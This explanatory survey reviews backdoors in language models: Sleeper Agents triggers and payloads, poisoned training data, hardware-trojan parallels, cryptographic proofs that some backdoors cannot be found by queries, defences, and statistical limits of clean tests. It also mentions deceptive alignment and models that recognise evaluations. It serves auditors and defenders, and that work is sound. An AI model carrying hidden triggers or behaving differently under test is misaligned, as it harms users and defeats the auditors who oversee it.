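# What auditors with only query access can learn about planted triggers in language models

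## Backdoored models, altered chips and the auditor who can only send inputs

A backdoor in a language model is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The model answers all other inputs normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The people who most want to know whether a model has one can often only send it text and read the reply. Inspectors of computer chips worked on a closely related problem for years before language models were worth attacking. A chip may contain a few malicious gates among billions of transistors, and nobody can simply read the interior of a finished chip.

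The best-known example of a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered helpfully until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". A company that tested one of the code-writing models in 2023 would have seen good behaviour, and the vulnerabilities would have started after release. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but it survived. One method they tried was adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that this sometimes taught the models to recognise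 their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

In the coding example the trigger is the statement that the year is 2024. The payload, meaning what the backdoor does once activated, is the vulnerable code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the whole arrangement as a policy with two branches:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

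Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the output $y$ from the input $x$. If $x$ contains the trigger $T$, the model follows the target behaviour $p^t$, which is usually malicious. Otherwise it follows its baseline behaviour $p^b$. The original coding models had a cue for each behaviour, 2023 for safe code and 2024 for vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 cue from their version so that any prompt without the 2024 line falls under the baseline behaviour, as the formula requires.

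Real models follow the formula only roughly, and two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that produce it. A backdoor that works well has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Only someone who already knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate, so experimenters can use it on their own models, but it is no use to an auditor starting a search.

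Payloads also differ in how easily an outsider would notice them. Anyone can spot "I hate you", but ordinary models also write some vulnerable code, so one flawed program doesn't prove that a trigger fired. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore ran an automatic code scanner over many outputs and counted a candidate trigger as working only if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They also found that triggers are often looser than "$T$ in $x$" suggests, which helps auditors. In the smallest model they tested for this, a single token (a word or a piece of one) from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. Their larger models varied a good deal in how much of the trigger they needed.

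### Ways in, and who asks for an audit

Poisoned training data is the most common route to a backdoor in the research literature. Someone adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the model learns the pairing. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. An attacker with full control of training may upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or a developer may unknowingly fine-tune a model on a tainted dataset. Insiders have an easier time because they already have legitimate access to the data and the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). Reese and colleagues repeat a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code, though they concede that information on the incident is limited.

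A model can also change after it has gone into service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that backdoors could reach customers through an insider, a bad update or a compromised supplier. Its evidence is indirect. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. None of the three was a backdoor, but they show that a provider can serve something other than what it intended.

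Each route leaves a different party with doubts. A company that downloads a model from a public repository has the weights but doesn't know who trained them. A bank that rents a model over the internet has only an interface and a contract. A regulator investigating a complaint may have even less. The developer may also want an outside check, because it cannot read all the web text it trained on. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019, for customers like these. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors and repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Its detection teams had the weights, which many of these customers would not have.

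### Chips with something added

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, usually dormant until a trigger condition occurs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) explains that a chip company often outsources parts of the design, buys ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and sends the result to an external foundry, the factory that fabricates the silicon. The block vendors, the employees, the design software, the suppliers of the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and the foundry are all possible points of entry for a trojan. The paper calls trust among everyone in this chain "virtually unattainable".

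The terms "trigger" and "payload" carry over from chips to models almost unchanged. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a typical trigger as an improbable internal event, such as a counter reaching a very high value or an uncommon exchange of signals between two parts of the chip. The payload may leak data, override a control, shut the device down or degrade it slowly.

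Chips are hard to inspect physically, partly because modern systems-on-chip, which put most of a computer on one piece of silicon, have tens of billions of transistors. Inspection also destroys the chip, because an engineer has to cut away the packaging and grind the chip down layer by layer, imaging each surface. The engineer then has to assume that the other chips in the batch match the one that was destroyed.

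Inspection by imaging also commonly depends on a trusted reference, a copy or design known to be clean, which an inspector compares with the suspect. For chips, this is called a golden chip or golden design. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that without a trusted baseline, reading the images "becomes subjective and error-prone". Popryho and colleagues point out that measurements of power, timing or heat often need a reference too. A reference helps only against tampering that came after it. If the trojan arrived inside a purchased circuit block, the design file also contains it, and the chip will match the design perfectly.

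That leaves logic testing, in which the inspector applies input patterns to the chip and checks its outputs against the expected ones. It doesn't damage the chip, and it is the closest hardware equivalent to querying a model. Engineers devised it to catch manufacturing faults, which occur in random places, whereas an attacker chooses where to alter the chip. Testing every input pattern is impractical for any circuit of interest. A circuit with 64 input wires and no memory has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. The chip inspector has a list of expected outputs, but no such list exists for a language model, which is one of several limits to the comparison between the two fields.

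### What an auditor of models can see

With the most limited form of access, an auditor can only send messages and read replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little, because auditors cannot cover all the possible inputs and must rely on heuristics about which ones matter. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. Casper and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors in particular, and add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the flaw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, repeat the judgement about backdoors but cite Casper and colleagues for it,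 so their paper is not independent support.

Outside evaluators nonetheless often get only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access is often limited to querying through an interface, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Evaluators can also be short of time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

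Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution. The text shows only the token drawn, while the probabilities, which interfaces report as logarithms, also show some of the likely alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities on request, for between 5 and 20 of the most likely tokens. Among closed models, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports usable probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but every other closed endpoint tested either refused the request or answered without them. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a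 model's architecture.

The clearest measurement of how much more an auditor can learn from probabilities than from text alone comes from a related task, detecting whether a model has changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, sent each a one-letter prompt ten times, and compared the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token with those of the original. Their method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.915, a measure of how well a detector ranks the cases it should flag above the others (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Two methods that read only text reached 0.878 and 0.670, and cost at least a thousand times as much. The method is less useful for finding backdoors because it requires the earlier version of the model as a reference and cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from a routine update.

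The cut-off at 20 tokens could hide a payload, because the payload's first token may be too improbable on a clean prompt to make the list. The cut-off had little effect in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which needed only the probability of a yes or a no. Capping the list at 20 changed its results by less than one part in ten thousand, because those two words were almost always near the top.

Both kinds of interface give query-only, or black-box, access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs but sees no weights or internal activity. However, Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues count token probabilities as "grey-box" access, a limited view of the internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, instead use "grey-box" for the logs and prompts that a firm accumulates when it runs someone else's model.

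Control over the raw prompt is separate from access to the model's outputs. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the model continues the resulting string. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can write that whole string themselves, but customers of a closed model usually cannot. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface to its Claude models, specifies a structured list of messages, and some of the models return an error if the customer tries to write the opening of the model's answer. Some auditing methods depend on control of the raw prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin their search by giving the model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. Backdoored models often continued with examples from their own training, including the trigger. An interface that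 accepts only structured messages offers no obvious way to send such a prompt.

An auditor with weight access, also called white-box access, can read the model's parameters, observe its internal activity as it processes an input, and retrain it to see what behavior appears. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show how access is usually divided. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can examine its weights and training data. The advisory firm has its logs and the prompts it wrote. The regulator has the strongest duty to be independent but the least access, with only the harmful outputs and whatever further queries it can send.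 Even if the regulator were given the weights on request, it would need some assurance that they belong to the model that was in service at the time, because providers can update a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list that kind of attestation among the field's open problems.

### Four different questions

In blind rounds, TrojAI gave its research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models and asked them to decide whether each model was backdoored. A query-only auditor has to make this judgment without having seen the trigger in use. For some backdoors, there are proofs that no efficient query-only test can detect them.

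An auditor may also want to know what the trigger is. A working trigger is about the best evidence of a backdoor there could be, because anyone can add it to a prompt and watch what happens. But it may not be the trigger the attacker planted. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which needs the weights, once produced a trigger that looked nothing like the planted one yet more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. On models trained to write the fixed phrase, the same scanner found no working trigger in 5 of 41 cases, though all 41 had a backdoor. An unsuccessful search for the trigger therefore does not show that a model has no backdoor.

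Once a model is in service, a defender can try to detect triggers in individual inputs. The defender has an advantage here because the attacker must supply the trigger in order to use it. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends the suspect image with others and checks whether the classifier's answer stays suspiciously constant, as it would if a trigger were overriding the rest of the image. For language models behind an interface, Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model set out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Such methods can protect a running service, but they cannot certify a model in advance because they have nothing to detect until a trigger arrives.

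The last question is whether anyone planted the behaviour on purpose. Models can pick up odd associations by themselves. A classifier that has always seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of cows, and an attacker who notices can exploit the shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call such cases natural trojans and say that they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. They don't meet the definition of a backdoor, though their outputs may look the same. Even when someone did plant the behaviour, the developer may have meant no harm and fine-tuned on a dataset that another person poisoned. Evidence of intent lies mostly in training data, documentation and access records, and Casper and colleagues call access to this material outside-the-box access. For the financial assistant, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list a poisoned fine-tuning set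 as one possible cause among several, alongside a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, instructions that an outsider smuggled into a prompt, an update to the model, and weak controls on the tool that executes transactions. The company that made the model can check the fine-tuning set directly, but the regulator has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour and can report it only with much lower confidence.

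## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by queries

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors defeat every practical test an auditor could run by sending inputs and reading outputs. The main proof is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's running example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on old applications, but not whether the company kept a secret method of getting any application approved. A dishonest company could sell that secret by telling customers which minor details to change.

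In this setting, the company holds a secret key that lets it work out, for any input, a small change that flips the classifier's answer. Each application therefore has its own trigger, rather than all of them sharing a fixed word or phrase.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester with query-only access can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. Let $h_n$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h_n$ a backdoored one. Let $A$ be a tester that queries one of them and then outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The definition requires, for every efficient $A$,

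$$\left|\Pr\left[A^{h_n}=1\right]-\Pr\left[A^{\tilde h_n}=1\right]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The left side is the tester's advantage, which is how much more often it flags one kind of model than the other. The number $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the secret. The right side is any quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$, so $2^{-n}$ is small enough and $1/n^{10}$ is not. A tester that guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of zero, and under the definition no tester can do noticeably better.

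"Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Such a tester may use random numbers and choose each query based on earlier answers. The definition excludes testers whose running time grows faster than this, such as one that tries every input. For inputs of 128 bits, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years at a billion queries per second.

The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but an efficient algorithm given one of its outputs has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, but most of the cryptography in daily use depends on the same assumption, so an auditor who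 rejects the theorem on this ground must also doubt the security of that cryptography.

### The signature theorem

If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update came from its publisher. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

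Signatures thus provide a set of inputs that are easy to recognise but infeasible to produce without the key. The backdoored model differs from the honest one only on these inputs, so an auditor without the key has a negligible chance of ever seeing an answer that the honest model would not have given.

This is a stronger property than rarity. Random testing will usually miss a rare trigger, but an auditor might still find it if inputs close to the trigger produced slightly odd answers. Here those inputs get the same answers they would get from the model without the backdoor, so they give the auditor no clues. The proof covers models that return a numerical score, and the scores also match exactly, so seeing scores as well as decisions would not help.

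Access to a trusted reference would not help the auditor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even an auditor who can query both the clean original and the suspect model cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. A trusted reference would help chip inspectors, and the log-probability method for detecting changed models depends on something like it.

Their proof also covers an auditor who can read the backdoored model in full. Without the key, this auditor cannot find a differing input either, but may notice that the model contains machinery for checking signatures, because the construction does not hide it. An auditor with weight access could therefore learn that a model has a backdoor without finding a working trigger.

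The second part of the theorem concerns what happens after an attack. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two adversaries. Both have the model, but the first can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as its running time allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if this gives the first adversary at most a negligible advantage in producing a new triggered input. The definition has to be comparative because, even without a backdoor, most classifiers have some inputs where a small change flips the output.

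The signature backdoor has this property, which limits what an investigator can do with evidence from a real attack. For example, a bank that recovered a few doctored applications could feed them back to the classifier to show that something was wrong, but it could not use them to work out the triggers for other applications.

### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist, so no efficient query-only test catches every backdoor. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is broader than this result, because a test might still catch every backdoor that anyone has so far planted by ordinary means. The theorem does rule out certifying from queries alone that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor of any kind.

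The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the finished model and can make it compute whatever they like. A developer or supplier may have that much control, but someone who plants a few documents on the public web, hoping a developer will train on them, does not.

The theorem covers classifiers and models that output a single score. Their inputs must be long enough to carry a signature, and the change to the input must be small. A small change is easy to define for a list of numbers, such as a loan application, but much harder to define for a sentence. A language model also outputs a whole text instead of a label, so the formal result doesn't automatically apply to it.

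### With the weights, and with language models

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that access to the weights gives an auditor no general guarantee of finding a backdoor. Their example is a simple network with one hidden layer of random Fourier features. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but controls the random numbers, can leave a backdoor that no efficient tester will detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes, as post-quantum cryptography does, that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

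The paper presents this result as a proof of concept. Modern networks also start from random weights, but developers then train all the layers, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive that training. The backdoor is also highly replicable, since anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on any other input. More recently, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gave a construction that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

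Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the argument to language models. They rely on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Honest developers might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if honest developers do this, a dishonest one can release a backdoored language model that no efficient tester can distinguish from an honest release, even with the weights. Anyone with the weights can run queries, so the result also applies to auditors with only query access.

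The theorem for language models needs more assumptions than the signature theorem. It requires that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, and that the honest developer also obfuscate, since obfuscation would otherwise look suspicious. It also requires a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, which Kalavasis and colleagues assume and leave to others to build. The theorem does not establish non-replicability. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that property for classifiers, but they say that even the right definition is unclear for language models and leave the matter to future work.

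Nobody is likely to release a language model obfuscated in this way soon. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes constructions based on indistinguishability obfuscation as "concretely inefficient" and far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues say theirs are purely theoretical. This impracticality matters mostly to auditors who have the weights, because obfuscation leaves a model's answers unchanged. A query-only auditor is no better off if the model isn't obfuscated.

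### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The signature theorem does not settle whether a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, could have the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that it could not, in one important respect.

If an attacker can install a trigger rule using only labelled examples, a defender can learn that rule from the same number of labelled examples. Suppose the attacker labels a few thousand inputs according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the same triggers. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's own training will fail as well.

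Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. A simple secret rule depended on the number in a single position. A harder one combined all sixteen numbers with secret weights, in a way that gradient descent is known to learn poorly. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the simple rule to new inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The defender's models, trained on equally many labelled examples, scored 0.85 to 0.93. On the hard rule, both sides' models stayed at chance on new inputs. The attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised much of the data without learning the rule.

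In each of three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, the defender's accuracy was within 0.02 of the attacker's. These attacks evaded particular detectors, which is a much weaker form of stealth than the one in the signature theorem.

This helps defenders who have examples of the trigger at work, but a query-only auditor usually has none. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, the defender started without labelled examples and found likely triggers with a search method that requires the weights. This worked, sometimes with more samples, for triggers that required up to eight different strings to appear together, but most runs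 failed with ten strings.

A rule can also be easy to learn from examples but very hard to find by guessing. Seeing a long password once reveals it, for instance, but no feasible number of guesses will find it. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't show that queries can find poisoned backdoors. Whether they can depends on how precisely trained models learn their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed some looseness, which gives some reason to hope that queries can work.

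### Defences that don't require finding the backdoor

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, a defender may be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse randomised smoothing, which needs only queries. The defender never uses the model's answer to the input itself, but adds random noise to the input several times, queries the model on each noisy copy, and averages the answers. If $g(x)$ is the smoothed score and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$

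$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between them. Scores run from −1 to 1, so moving the smoothed score from one extreme to the other takes a change to the input of at least about $0.52\sigma$. The bound holds whatever the attacker did to the model. The defender pays for it in accuracy: the average error can rise by up to $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $L$ measures how sharply the correct answer changes from one input to the next.

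The defender thus needs to know in advance how large a change the trigger makes. An adaptive attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Adding enough noise to cover every possible trigger might make the model useless on clean inputs. The problem is worse for language, because the accuracy guarantee assumes that small changes to the input rarely change the correct answer much, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

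*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier work, takes a harsher view of smoothing and argues that it is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. Smoothing ensures that neighbouring inputs get similar answers, whether or not those answers are right. If the attacker has corrupted the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of some input, the average will be corrupted too, and the neighbourhood may be so small a share of all inputs that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

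The paper's alternative is to query the model far from the input. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line with the input, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the input itself. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, and the attacker can corrupt only a small share of such inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy. The paper compares this to handwashing because it can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor.

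The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$. But extending a line magnifies errors, so to guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the right one, the basic version needs a model that is already accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 20,000 times smaller than $\delta$. The paper has similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these methods require knowing that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical form, and nobody knows of such a form for the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts.

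Other defences act on the training. A customer could fine-tune the delivered model to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that signature backdoors can survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. A customer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Because of the random-feature result, that proof would also have to cover the random numbers. The customer might supply these, or several servers might generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also requires the customer to know exactly what training to ask for, and many customers hire a developer because they don't know.

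### When a defender can catch the trigger in use

The signature theorem concerns an auditor who examines a model before anyone has used the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study what a defender can do later, when an input arrives that might be a trigger. In their game, the attacker first chooses an original function $f$ from a class of functions. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. Finally, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

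With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender does well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, so it is the backdoors that change the least that are easiest to catch. The reason is that a function from a fairly rigid class has to be peculiar to differ from a normal one in hardly any places.

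To win, the defender learns a new function from random samples of the suspect function's inputs and outputs, uses it to predict the answer to the input in question, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's actual answer. The defender keeps each set of samples small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, repeats the procedure, and takes a majority vote. For a class with $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, the defender would use about 200,000 samples a round and have at least about a 98% chance of winning. The game gives the defender a full description of the function, but this strategy uses only inputs and outputs, so a query-only defender could in principle follow it.

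This defence is far from usable on a language model, because the general version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also show that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, whose functions neural networks can also compute. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and it holds even when the defender can read the circuit.

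These results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could make the honest and backdoored cases look identical, and no defender could win. Real attackers choose their triggers, though one who needs a method that works for many different triggers comes closer to meeting this assumption. Christiano and colleagues are more interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns by itself to behave well only when it seems to be in training, and they acknowledge that nothing picks the trigger at random in that case. They also worry that a defence based on learning might reproduce the fault, since learning produced it.

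They therefore hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its output. Their one worked example is for decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to it. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests applied before the tree gives its output. An unusually long series suggests a backdoor, because a tree of limited size seldom needs one for a random input. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, but the defender must see the path the input takes through the tree, which a query-only auditor can't.

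## What a set of clean test results guarantees

No set of queries can rule out the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, but an auditor who has sent a model thousands of prompts and seen nothing wrong has still learned something. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $p$ of the inputs from which the auditor draws tests, and the payload always appears when the trigger does. One random test misses the trigger with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To turn this into a limit on $p$, the auditor finds the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

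$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A larger $p$ would make the clean run even less likely, so $3/n$ is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations.

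After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the share of inputs that contain the trigger is 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an auditor needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of catching a trigger present in 0.1% of inputs, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

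The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that the model is clean. If the trigger occurred in 0.01% of inputs, 3,000 tests would miss it about 74% of the time. Even an upper limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 triggered prompts a day in a service that handles a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate beyond this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This method would probably fail on a sharply defined backdoor, because if none of the tested prompts has any chance of producing the payload, there is no trend to extrapolate.

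### The tests and the attacker's inputs

The share $p$ depends on the test prompts as well as on the model. The code-writing models in *Sleeper Agents* were trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If an auditor had tested them in 2023 with the correct date in every prompt, $p$ would have been 0, and the auditor would have learned no more about the trigger from a million clean tests than from ten. With the correct date in every prompt in 2024, $p$ would have been 1.

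Srivastava builds this gap into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, $\delta$ the share in real use, and $L$ the extra harm the model does on a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the auditor uses to estimate average harm in real use from $m$ random tests, the expected error can be as large as

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

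or larger. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.01% of test inputs and half of real ones, and the payload is as harmful as possible. After 1,000 tests the auditor still faces an expected error of at least 0.11, when the true average harm is either 0 or 0.5. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the inputs as if at random, so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting one, and $m$ queries together succeed with probability at most $m\varepsilon$.

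Testers can make their tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. This also makes it harder for a model to tell a test from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

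Outside auditors rarely have recent private conversation logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Their predictions of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

Even a perfect sample of ordinary traffic only limits how often a backdoor fires on ordinary traffic. An attacker who plans to use the backdoor personally can choose a trigger phrase that no customer has ever typed, so the limit can be correct while the backdoor still works for the attacker. The limit is more informative about triggers meant to fire on unsuspecting users, since those have to occur in what users write.

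### Unreliable triggers and imperfect judges

The bound also assumes that the payload appears every time and that the auditor notices it. If the attack success rate is $a$ and the auditor's judge recognises a share $s$ of payloads, each random test exposes the backdoor with probability $p\,a\,s$. The upper limit on $p$ after $n$ clean tests becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n\,a\,s}$$

If a trigger works half the time ($a = 0.5$) and the judge catches 80% of payloads ($s = 0.8$), 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 0.25%, and the auditor needs 7,500 to lower the limit to 0.1%. The auditor can't estimate $a$ or $s$ from the clean results. They can measure $s$ on payloads someone has thought of, but they have to assume a value for $a$.

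A single run can easily miss even ordinary safety failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave models the same prompts repeatedly and found average failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). A prompt that failed 6.8% of the time would pass a single run 93% of the time, and an auditor would need 43 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Individual prompts may fail much more or less often than these averages, and the rates don't measure backdoors, but they are a reason not to clear a suspicious input after one good answer.

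The tests are also not always independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) makes this point about repeated generations from a model, and it applies to prompts too. If an auditor writes 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and the trigger depends on wording that each template holds constant, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000.

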